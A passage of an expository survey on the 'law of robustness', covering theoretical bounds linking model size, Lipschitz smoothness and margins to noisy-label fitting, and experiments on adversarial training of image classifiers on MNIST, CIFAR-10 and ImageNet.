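where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this allows four clusters, although the dataset has 1,000 classes. A more careful proof might reduce the factor of 10⁴.

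If the data consist of very many isolated points, a smooth model can be much smaller. Suppose the inputs come from a fixed list of a trillion points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, all at least 1 apart. A training sample of 10,000 points almost certainly contains no repeats. A model with this list built in can store each training point as two numbers, its position in the list and its label, and place a bump there. It needs 20,000 parameters instead of about 10 million, and its Lipschitz constant is still about 2.

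Wu and colleagues prove a weaker bound that covers such data. For any distribution of inputs in the unit ball, and for any norm, a model that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

ε · √(n/p).

Their proof replaces isoperimetry with the simpler fact that a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most 2L over a ball of diameter 2. The resulting limit on large deviations does not get stronger as the dimension rises, so the factor d disappears from the bound.

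Bubeck and Sellke mention an intermediate case, the Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of a smooth function but allows more frequent large deviations than isoperimetry does. They say it would give a bound of order n√d/p. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, each with 3,072 input values.

| Condition on the inputs | Lower bound | Size at which the bound reaches 1 | Value for CIFAR-10 |
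|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | nd | 154 million |
| Poincaré inequality | n√d/p | n√d | 2.8 million |
| Bounded inputs only | √(n/p) | n | 50,000 |

Wu and colleagues infer that about n parameters may be enough to fit general data smoothly. This is true, up to a factor of two, for the list of isolated points. But a weaker lower bound does not show that a small model suffices for any particular dataset, and data that satisfy isoperimetry still require about nd parameters. The bound also adds little to the classical rule that fitting n noisy labels takes about n parameters even without smoothness, because √(n/p) is already down to about 1 at that size.

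As support, Wu and colleagues note that a model with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. That is 20 parameters per image, far below the 3,072 per image in the first row. But this result would also be consistent with the original law if the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were about 20, so we can't use it to choose between the two bounds.

"A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry" also presents its √(n/p) bound as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for weights of polynomial size. But the conjectured bound for m units is √(n/m), or about √(nd/p), which is larger by a factor of √d.

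The other bound, of order n^(1/d), does not depend on the number of parameters. It holds because, among n points in a d-dimensional ball, some must be within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and noise gives some of these neighbours different labels.

Crowding matters only for low-dimensional data with very many examples. For n^(1/d) to reach 10, a dataset needs 1,000 examples in three dimensions, 10 billion in ten dimensions and 10⁷⁸⁴ in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The proof also multiplies n^(1/d) by at most ε/768, so the slope it guarantees is much smaller than n^(1/d). In high dimensions, only the bounds that involve p can be informative.

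Wu and colleagues suggest that using fewer training examples might improve robustness when a dataset is very large for its dimension. This applies only to models that fit the noise, and it can reduce accuracy. They prove that for some distributions, any method that returns a function with a fixed Lipschitz constant needs exponentially many examples in the dimension d to achieve low error. For example, in ten dimensions with a Lipschitz constant of 1, there is a distribution on which any such method needs at least 524,288 examples to get its average error less than 0.25 above the noise level.

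### Other losses and other measures of smoothness

Das and colleagues prove a version of the law for cross-entropy and other Bregman divergences, a family of losses for which the best prediction is the average label given the input. With two classes and one label in ten flipped, the best prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and its expected cross-entropy is 0.325. A network whose training loss is below 0.325 has therefore begun to fit the flipped labels. This version also covers predictions with several components, such as one probability for each class.

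These results still measure smoothness by slope, which does not determine how far an input is from the decision boundary. Von Berg and colleagues instead use the average margin, which measures that distance. This works even for a classifier whose output jumps between −1 and 1, because moving an input changes its distance to the boundary by at most the length of the move. The signed distance, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so isoperimetry applies to it.

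For a finite class of N classifiers, let R* be the lowest error rate on new data that any of them achieves. Von Berg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and with high probability, every classifier whose training error is at least ε below R* has an average margin of at most order

(1/ε) · √(c · log N / (nd)),

or of order √(c · log(1/ε) / d) if that is larger. With log N = p, a model with about n parameters has an average margin of at most order 1/√d. The limit reaches a fixed size only when p is of order nd, the same threshold as in the original law.

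With a single isoperimetric distribution, the average margin cannot be much larger than 1/√d unless the classifier is nearly useless. The signed distance to the boundary is nearly constant, so if it is large on average, it has the same sign for almost every input. For d = 1,000 and c = 1, any classifier with an average margin of 0.2 gives more than 99.8% of inputs the same label. The law is more relevant to mixtures of such distributions, and von Berg and colleagues say it extends to them. A classifier can then give different answers on separate clusters, and the law limits how much noise it can memorise while keeping a large margin.

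The result for finite classes is difficult to extend to models with real-valued parameters, because a tiny change in a parameter can flip every answer. For example, a classifier that takes the sign of w · tanh(x) reverses all its labels when w moves from just above zero to just below. For such models, von Berg and colleagues put an upper limit on the average score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than the average margin, so the average margin itself could exceed the limit. Networks with finite-precision weights form a finite class, so the finite-class result limits their average margin directly.

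The experiments on how margins change with network size used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks with binary (0 or 1) units trained on MNIST. Every network analysed had at least 99% training accuracy. Margins were estimated by attacking each image at increasing radii until the predicted class changed.

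Average margins grew with width in all these groups, including the networks with jumping units, whose score functions are not Lipschitz. For eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the increase levelled off at larger widths. Between widths of 256 and 2,048, the number of parameters rises from about 1.2 million to 36 million, which raises the law's upper limit on the margin by a factor of about 5. The widest network still has far fewer than nd parameters, but the levelling off does not contradict the law, because margins can stay below the limit.

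Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the margins approach the value for the best possible classifier. They acknowledge that these networks, with about 50% test accuracy, are far from that classifier, and say the right comparison is the best classifier a fully connected network can achieve. The experiments agree with the law but do not isolate it as the cause, since wider networks also had better test accuracy. In a further experiment that directly varied the geometry of artificial Gaussian data, margins improved less reliably with width when the data were less concentrated.

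Some measures of smoothness do not trade off against network size. One is the Barron norm of a two-layer network, which is the sum over all units of the absolute output weight times the length of the input weight vector. Bubeck and Sellke cite *Network size and size of the weights in memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) as showing that a network can be optimal in both Barron norm and size.

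This is compatible with the law because the optimal Barron norm is large. A single ReLU unit of norm 1 can reach an average agreement of only about 1/√n with n random ±1 labels, so fitting them takes a norm of order √n at any width. The Lipschitz constant can be much smaller, because the slopes of units that are steep in different places don't add up. Extra units can therefore reduce the Lipschitz constant even where they can't reduce the Barron norm.

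### Models that are large enough but still not robust

Whether a large enough model becomes robust depends on which function training selects from those the model can represent. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) examined this for two simplified kinds of network in *Beyond the universal law of robustness*.

In a random-feature model, the hidden layer's weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights. A neural tangent kernel model replaces a network with its linear approximation around the random starting weights. Training can adjust the hidden layer too, but changing a weight changes the output only in proportion.

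Bombari and colleagues found that the random-feature model stays non-robust at any size, even with more parameters than the law requires, but that the neural tangent kernel model can reach the law's lower bound. The result shows that adding parameters does not guarantee that a trained model will be robust. It does not show which of the two models a practical network resembles, because neither learns new features as an ordinary network does.

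### From training data to new data

The law relates the Lipschitz constant to errors on the training data, but users of a model care about attacks on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". Work by More and colleagues addresses part of it using the robust error, which is the largest squared error an attacker can cause by perturbing an input within l2 radius r.

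Suppose that a function has Lipschitz constant L and a training error of σ² − ε. An attack of size r changes its output by at most L·r, so its robust error on the training data is at most (√(σ² − ε) + L·r)². On new data, the robust error is at least σ², because even without an attack no predictor has a lower expected error. The gap between the two is therefore at least

σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + L·r)².

If σ² is 0.36 and a model with a Lipschitz constant of 2 fits every label, its robust training error at radius 0.1 is at most 0.04, but its robust error on new data is at least 0.36. A smooth model that has memorised noise can seem far more robust on its training data than on new data.

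More and colleagues then ask how steep such a model must be. When they consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they obtain a lower bound of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues did. When they consider only functions with a small robust error on new data, the bound levels off at order 1/r as n increases, for a fixed radius r.

They interpret this as a change in how the Lipschitz constant scales. But every function covered by the second bound also fits the training data below the noise level, so the bound of order n^(1/d) applies to it too. The dependence on r therefore reflects what this method can prove and does not show that such functions can be less steep.

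Both bounds are informative only when n^(1/d) is large, which excludes CIFAR-10 at its full pixel dimension. They cover only squared error, and More and colleagues leave experiments to future work. Neither bound includes the number of parameters. More and colleagues say it would enter only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry, so how model size affects robust error on new data remains open.

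## Experiments on whether larger models are more robust

The law of robustness alone is not enough to determine how large a particular network has to be, so Bubeck and Sellke compared it with an earlier experiment on handwritten digits to get a rough idea.

### The jump on MNIST

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained convolutional networks of several sizes on MNIST. The smallest had a convolutional layer with 2 filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), another with 4, and a fully connected layer with 64 units. They made each larger network by doubling all three numbers. At each size they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, using an l-infinity radius of 0.3.

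Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters, because most are weights leading into the fully connected layer. Before this layer, the network shrinks the image to a 7 by 7 grid, so 4 filters pass on 4 × 49 = 196 numbers, and connecting these to 64 units takes 196 × 64 = 12,544 weights.

| Size relative to the smallest | Filters in the two layers | Fully connected units | Weights into the fully connected layer |
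|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 64 | 12,544 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 128 | 50,176 |
| 4 | 8 and 16 | 256 | 200,704 |
| 8 | 16 and 32 | 512 | 802,816 |
| 16 | 32 and 64 | 1,024 | 3,211,264 |

Bubeck and Sellke estimated from the published plot that robust accuracy rose sharply, from roughly 10% to roughly 90%, at about 200,000 parameters (relative size 4 in the table). Accuracy then rose more slowly, to about 95% at 3 million parameters.

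The 10% is what a network gets by guessing. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training made their small networks give the same answer for every digit, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. No attack can change a constant answer, so these networks keep their 10% at any radius. The jump therefore marks the size at which adversarial training began to work, rather than a gradual gain in smoothness.

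Mądry and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the decision boundary. An ordinary classifier only has to put each digit on the correct side, but a robust one also has to put a box of altered digits around it on that side, which can require a much more complicated boundary. They support this by reporting that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily as they enlarged the network.

The training method probably accounts for part of the jump. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) used a modified form of adversarial training on networks of the same design, starting at half the smallest size in the table. Only the smallest network collapsed to giving the same answer for every input, and only in one setting. But avoiding collapse is much easier than reaching 90% robust accuracy, so this result does not show that tiny networks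 can be robust.

### The comparison with nd

Under the law, a model that fits noisy data smoothly needs about nd parameters. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images, and Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension d between 15 and 150, so nd is between 0.9 and 9 million. In the experiment, accurate and robust networks appeared between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the match "far from perfect" but much better than the match with the classical rule of one parameter per example, which they put on the order of 10,000 parameters.

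They describe the comparison as highly speculative and list several mismatches between the theorem and the experiment:

- The theorem measures smoothness in l2, but the networks faced l-infinity attacks.
- The theorem needs noisy labels, and MNIST has very few, so Bubeck and Sellke substitute the error rate of a good ordinary model.
- Nobody knows the right dimension. Published estimates for MNIST are slightly above 10, but the spread of the data also matters. For isoperimetry, a sphere of radius ½ in 10 dimensions behaves like a unit sphere in 40.
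- The theorem relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on test images. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a model with high robust test accuracy also has a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant.

The classical rule also fits the results better than they suggest. It requires one parameter per image, or 60,000 parameters, which lies between relative sizes 2 and 4 in the table. If size 2 was the last to fail, the true threshold could be anywhere between about 50,000 and 200,000 parameters, a range that includes 60,000. To distinguish the two rules, an experiment would have to change the effective dimension while keeping the number of images fixed, which cannot be done with a single dataset.

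### The estimate for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke then applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. They took the effective dimension to be roughly a hundredth of the number of values, or about 2,000. Multiplying the number of images by the effective dimension gives about 3 × 10¹⁰, and they concluded that a good robust model would need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹ at the time. They raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

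This estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. One of the studies they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. The figure of 14 million images counts the whole ImageNet collection, while most robust classifiers are trained on the standard benchmark, which has about 1.2 million.

| Training images | Effective dimension | nd |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
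| 1.2 million | 2,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 1.2 million | 40 | 48 million |

According to the last row, the networks of 2021 were already large enough, so a model's size alone cannot confirm or refute the estimate. Experiments that measure how much robust accuracy rises with size, and how much of the gain has other causes, provide more useful evidence.

### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, adversarially trained ResNets of increasing depth on ImageNet. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds a correction to its input. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255 and had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

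| Layers | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Robust accuracy rose with each increase in depth. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 percentage points, while the same change under ordinary training added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks usually considered deep are too shallow for adversarial training, because they underfit the altered images. Accuracy on clean images also rose, so part of the gain in robustness may come from a better classifier.

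Quadrupling the depth raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points in total. Changes to the training method also raised it. For the 152-layer network, using 2,048 images per training step instead of 4,096 raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points, and leaving clean images out of training raised it by 18.3 points, from 20.9% to 39.2%.

The attack had a large radius, 16/255, but it succeeded only if the model gave one specific wrong answer out of 999. In the more common test, the radius is 4/255 and any wrong answer counts. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes that test as harder to defend against, so the 46.7% cannot be compared with later figures for it.

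### Size against data on CIFAR-10

Experiments on CIFAR-10 separate the effects of model size and data better, because researchers have trained the same networks on very different numbers of images. For *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models, mostly Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer than ordinary ResNets. Some trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Others also used 500,000 similar pictures from the internet, which an ordinary classifier had labelled.

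Their final training method combined several improvements, including averaging the network's weights over the course of training. With the extra images, it gave a robust accuracy of 62.80% for a network with 36 million parameters and 65.88% for one with 267 million, so a sevenfold increase in size added 3.1 points. The extra images added 8.7 points for the larger network, which reached 57.20% without them. With a simpler training method, the extra images raised the smaller network's robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%.

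Wang, Pang and colleagues (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023) then raised robust accuracy again, to 70.69%, with a network of the same design and size (267 million parameters) as Gowal and colleagues' largest. They added training images from a diffusion model, which learns to produce new pictures by gradually removing noise, and used no outside photographs.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed that this network was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. With the same compute, they trained a network less than a third the size on more images and achieved higher robust accuracy. All figures below are for an l-infinity radius of 8/255 under AutoAttack.

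| Study | Parameters | Images beyond CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 186 million | none | 56.86% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 267 million | none | 57.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 36 million | 500,000 from the internet | 62.80% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 267 million | 500,000 from the internet | 65.88% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 267 million | generated | 70.69% |
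| Bartoldson and colleagues | 79 million | generated | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 366 million | generated | 73.71% |

These results weaken the idea that networks lack robustness only because they are too small. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, nd is at most 154 million, even if each of the 3,072 values in an image counts as a dimension. Gowal and colleagues' largest network has 267 million parameters. Ignoring constant factors, it was big enough by the law's standard, yet attacks still fooled it on more than 40% of test images.

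More data then made it more robust, even though more data also raises nd. With 550,000 images, nd at the full pixel dimension is 1.7 billion, over six times the number of parameters. The result is consistent with the theorem, which limits smoothness only for models that fit their training data below the noise level. But it suggests that the main obstacle on CIFAR-10 was robustness on new images, which the theorem does not cover.

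Extra images help only if they are suitable. When Gowal and colleagues increased the number of extra internet images from 500,000 to a million, robust accuracy fell by 0.23 points. They had added the best matches first, so the later images were less likely to belong to any of CIFAR-10's classes.

### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a formula that relates robustness to size and data. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using generators of different quality. For perfectly realistic images, their fitted formula is

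loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48.

Here N is the number of parameters (p in the law of robustness), D is the number of training images, and the loss combines errors on clean and attacked test images. The last term is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. They also found that robust accuracy is close to 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, the highest value the formula allows.

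Real generators are not perfect. For the best one they used, the fitted constants give about 7.5 in place of 9.89 and 0.56 in place of 0.48. Putting in the size and data of their best network gives the following predictions:

| Parameters | Training images | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 500 million | 74% |
| 3.66 billion | 500 million | 76% |
| 366 million | 5 billion | 76% |
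| Unlimited | 500 million | 78% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 84% |

The first row is close to the measured 73.71%. A network ten times as large would gain only about two points, and so would one trained on ten times as many images. The formula also has no threshold, and robustness improves gradually between 6 and 316 million parameters, with no jump like the one on MNIST.

With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network has to train on fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that it is best to increase both at roughly the same rate, so ten times the computation should go to a network with about three times as many parameters, trained on about three times as many images. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same result. Searching for adversarial examples makes each step of adversarial training take about nine times as much computation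 as an ordinary training step. They estimate that reaching human performance on this test would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network.

To understand the ceiling, they asked three members of their team to label the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, almost the same as the ceiling in the formula, if we assume that people would also label the other 7,371 images correctly. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or produced something that looked like another class. These do not count as adversarial examples under Petersen and Zech's definition. Without them, the network's accuracy would be 79.49%.

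The agreement between the two 90% figures may be a coincidence. The benchmark counts the original label as correct even when people no longer see the original object, so a network could in principle score higher than people do. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that such a classifier exists for the CIFAR-10 images, since the classes are far more than 16/255 apart. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the ceiling by extending a curve well beyond the sizes they tested, and only for one network design. Their study is better evidence that returns diminish in the range they tested than that accuracy can never exceed 90%.

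### ImageNet models with a billion parameters

In 2022, robust accuracy on ImageNet was still low at the usual radius of 4/255. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 34.62% for ViT-B, a transformer with 86 million parameters, and 38.61% for Swin-B, a transformer of similar size. A change in the training method had raised ViT-B's accuracy from 28.81%, a gain of nearly six points, without adding parameters.

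Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained much larger networks on much more data. They used DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion images from the web, and then ImageNet. To save computation, they trained mostly on small images of 84 by 84 pixels and used larger ones only at the end. Their largest network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters. It reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% robust accuracy, which was 11.4 points above the previous record.

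Most of the improvement since 2022 cannot be due to size alone. ViT-g/14 has about 12 times as many parameters as ViT-B, but it also trained on roughly a thousand times as many different images. A comparison within the 2024 study isolates size better. Wang, Li and colleagues trained ViT-H/14, which has about 0.6 billion parameters, on the same schedule as ViT-g/14, and it reached 69.8%. ViT-g/14 is about 1.6 times as large and scored 1.2 points higher, with the same clean accuracy. This is only one pair of networks, but it suggests that size still helps at this scale.

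ViT-g/14 has a tenth as many parameters as the lower end of Bubeck and Sellke's range for ImageNet. Whether its performance counts against their estimate depends on what qualifies as a "good" robust model. Its 71% accuracy under attack is far higher than that of ImageNet models when Bubeck and Sellke wrote, but attacks still succeed on many images that it otherwise classifies correctly.

The comparison also depends on the number of training images. With a billion images and an effective dimension of 40, nd is 40 billion. ViT-g/14 has only about one parameter per training image, so by this count it is 40 times too small. But training at this scale uses each web image only a few times, which leaves the network little opportunity to memorise wrong labels. If it never fits the noise, the law sets no minimum size for it, and the figure of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters does not apply.

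Recent gains have also come from better training signals. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier on a diffusion model's images and also to match the model's internal representations. This improved adversarial training consistently across several datasets. The four strong ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested in 2026 had robust accuracies of 42% to 62%, so high robustness is still far from standard, even among models designed for it.

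### Scale without adversarial training

Large amounts of data alone do not produce comparable robustness. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) examined networks that Facebook had trained in the ordinary way on about a billion Instagram images. These networks were much better than ImageNet-trained networks at recognising blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures, but adversarial examples were still fairly easy to find. Wang, Li and colleagues used a similar number of images, and the main difference was that they trained their networks on attacked versions of them.

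Increasing size alone also has a limited effect. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks with ordinary training were more resistant to single-step attacks, especially when the perturbations were small. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) repeated the comparison with a stronger attack on networks of increasing width and concluded that extra capacity brings no real robustness. Apparent gains from size may therefore result from testing with a weak attack. This is less of a concern for the CIFAR-10 results above, which all use AutoAttack.

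Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate of attacks by 13.4%, against 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. This seems to reverse the pattern on CIFAR-10, but the two studies measured different things. Zimmerli's attacks were random changes, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, none of which searches for the worst perturbation near an image. The models also differed in design and training method, so the averages do not isolate the effect of size. Some models trained on smaller but carefully selected datasets were more robust than others trained on far more data.

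Larger models also do better under adversarial training outside standard image benchmarks. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) trained vision transformers with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters on a robot task and repeated each run five times. Under adversarial training, the larger models were more accurate. Ordinary training still gave the highest accuracy on clean inputs, but it gave no protection against attacks.

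### Width and depth

A network with a given number of parameters can be made wider or deeper, and the choice affects robustness. Gowal and colleagues compared a 46-layer network with a wider 28-layer one that took about as long to train. The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher without extra data and 0.66 points higher with it. They concluded that deeper models can do better than wider ones with the same number of parameters.

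Too much width can even make results worse. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) trained MNIST networks with a method that proves their robustness within an l-infinity radius of 0.1. The table gives the share of test images for which the proof failed or the answer was wrong.

| Relative width | Error not ruled out by the proof | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.51% | 2.27% |
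| 2 | 5.46% | 1.55% |
| 4 | 4.94% | 1.33% |
| 8 | 4.79% | 1.32% |
| 16 | 5.27% | 1.36% |

The first three doublings of width lowered the proven bound on error, but the last one raised it, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Each increase in depth lowered the bound, from 5.28% to 4.37% and then to 4.20%. The widest networks differ by only about half a percentage point, or some 50 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, so a single training run at each width is weak evidence that the trend reverses. The bound may also have become looser as the networks widened, in which case the true number of errors might not have risen.

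A decline at large widths is compatible with the law of robustness, which sets only a minimum size. In most of the experiments described earlier, wider networks had gentler slopes or larger average margins. But those networks were trained in the ordinary way, and their measured slopes rose before they fell.

The evidence on depth seems to conflict. Khromov and Singh found that ordinarily trained networks became steeper with more layers, whereas Xie and Yuille's deeper networks were more robust. Adversarial training directly penalises steepness near the training images, which may allow a deep network to use its extra layers without becoming easier to fool. The networks also differed in size, with at most five hidden layers in the first study and hundreds in the second. Xie and Yuille varied both depth and training method, but they measured accuracy, not slopes, so their results do not show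 whether adversarial training reverses the effect of depth on steepness.

All these networks had their final size before training began. Removing parameters from a large network after training tests how many it needs in a different way, because the large network may learn a robust function that a small one could represent but would not have learned if trained from scratch.

### Why the bound does not carry over to language models

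A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. A token cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, and the size of a change from one word to another depends on how a researcher chooses to measure distance between texts. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the rest of the network is a continuous function of those numbers. A researcher could study the slopes of that function, although standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for every input. But most small movements away from a token's numbers do not correspond to any text, and an attacker can replace one token with another whose numbers are far away. Researchers therefore cannot use the expression √(nd/p) or robust accuracy on images to work out the minimum size of a robust language model. The image experiments are more relevant to how much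 computation training takes. Bartoldson and colleagues needed over 10²¹ operations to make a classifier of tiny photographs moderately robust, and they cite researchers who doubt that similar protection for large language models is practical.

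## Whether small networks can be made robust

The theorem behind the law of robustness covers only networks that fit noisy labels with error below the noise level, so it does not prove the law's strongest form, that small networks cannot be robust. Four other lines of work bear on that claim: proofs about how many parameters a robust fit requires, proofs about which solutions training reaches, networks with a built-in limit on their slope, and the compression of large networks into small ones.

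### Fitting the training points with room around each

For n training points from two classes, let s be half the smallest distance between points of opposite classes. No classifier can be correct everywhere within a radius larger than s of every training point, because the balls around the closest two points of opposite classes would overlap. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) therefore express the radius r as a share of this limit, q = r/s, and study how many parameters a ReLU network needs to label every ball correctly for any dataset.

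If a network only has to be correct at the data points themselves (q = 0), it needs very few parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about √n parameters can fit n reasonably separated points, far fewer than the one per example that the classical rule requires. Such a network stores the labels in the digits of its weights. A million coin-flip labels contain a million bits, so a thousand weights have to hold about a thousand bits each. With ordinary 32-bit weights, the same labels take at least 31,250 parameters.

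The table gives Kim and colleagues' bounds for n = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column holds for the hardest datasets, and easier ones may need fewer.

| Radius as a share of the limit, q | Parameters that are always enough | Parameters that some datasets need |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/(5n√d), about 6 × 10⁻⁹ | √n, about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1/√d, about 0.03 | n, or 1 million | about 3,000 |
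| 0.1 | nd²q⁴, or 100 million | about 12,000 |
| 0.5 | nd²q⁴, or 63 billion | about 250,000 |

So a network doesn't have to be larger to be robust when the radius is tiny, but the known constructions become very large as the radius grows. For the radii that matter in practice, the two columns are too far apart to determine how large a network has to be.

Part of the lower bound comes from the width of the first hidden layer, which must be at least q² times the smaller of n − 1 and d. To see why, suppose the dataset consists of the origin, labelled −1, and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, labelled +1. The output of a first layer with m units depends only on the projection of the input onto an m-dimensional subspace. The squared lengths of the d projected points add up to at most m, so at least one of them lies within √(m/d) of the origin. If q is larger than √(m/d),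 the projections of the balls around that point and the origin overlap, so the network gives the same output for two inputs with opposite labels.

For CIFAR-10, the usual l-infinity attack radius of 0.031 is about 29% of the limit that Yang and colleagues measured. Kim and colleagues prove the same bound on width for the l-infinity norm. Under that bound, the hardest dataset of this shape would need about 260 units in the first layer, and therefore about 800,000 weights. Many networks in use are far larger.

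The other part of the lower bound uses the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Kim and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues (2019) with an early result of this kind. When q is large, a class that can robustly fit any labels on any well-separated set of n points has a VC dimension of at least order nd. A ReLU network with p parameters has a VC dimension of at most order p², so p must be at least of order √(nd).

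This is much less than the nd parameters in the law of robustness, mainly because the VC argument allows weights of unlimited precision. When precision is limited, Bubeck and Sellke's argument for finite classes, applied to the signed distance from the decision boundary, gives a higher count. Among N classifiers, one can be expected to leave room r around n random points with coin-flip labels only if log N is at least of order

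n · d · r².

This equals n at r = 1/√d, which agrees with the second row of the table when s is close to 1. It equals nd at a fixed radius. A small network with limited precision can therefore fit random labels robustly, but only within a small radius.

The number of parameters needed also depends on whether zero weights are counted. Kim and colleagues count them. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, count only non-zero weights, and by that measure about nd parameters are enough for any radius below half the limit.

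### Robustness on data the network has not seen

Li and colleagues also studied new inputs, for which their lower bound grows exponentially with the dimension. The bound holds even when a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly and points of opposite classes are far apart.

Their proof places points on a grid with K positions along each of d − 1 axes, then shifts each point slightly up or down along the last axis. The direction of the shift determines the point's class, so a classifier that uses only the last coordinate makes no errors. A robust classifier cannot rely on that coordinate, because the shift is far smaller than the perturbation radius. It must fit the label of each grid position separately, and the labels can follow any pattern.

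With K = 5 and 784 dimensions, there are 5⁷⁸³ grid positions, or about 10⁵⁴⁷. A network that can represent every pattern of labels on them needs a very large VC dimension and, by the theorem, at least on the order of 5^(783/6) parameters, or about 10⁹¹. Smaller networks misclassify at least a fixed share of inputs under attack for some of these patterns.

The result is a worst case. The labels of neighbouring grid positions are unrelated, so a network can only memorize them. The two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are the opposite extreme, because a rule with two parameters is accurate and robust on new points in any number of dimensions. Real images are far more regular than the grid, but nobody has measured how much of that regularity a robust classifier could use.

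Li and colleagues prove a gentler version for data on a surface with k dimensions inside the larger space. The sufficient number of parameters is then exponential in roughly k instead of d, and for some classes an exponential number is also necessary. The necessary number is of order

(2s · √(d/k))^(−k/2),

where 2s is the smallest l-infinity distance between the classes. For MNIST, d is 784, k is about 10 and Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.737. The expression is then about 0.0001, so the bound does not rule out even a very small robust network for digits.

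Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops between training and test images because networks have limited expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. The CIFAR-10 experiments fit this poorly, because networks of the same size became much more robust when they trained on more images. Networks of that size can therefore represent a more robust function than the one they learned from fewer images.

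### When training reaches the fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) describes a case in which a robust network exists but training provably arrives at a fragile one. The networks are two-layer ReLU networks trained with logistic or exponential loss, using gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). The n inputs have length √d and labels of +1 or −1.

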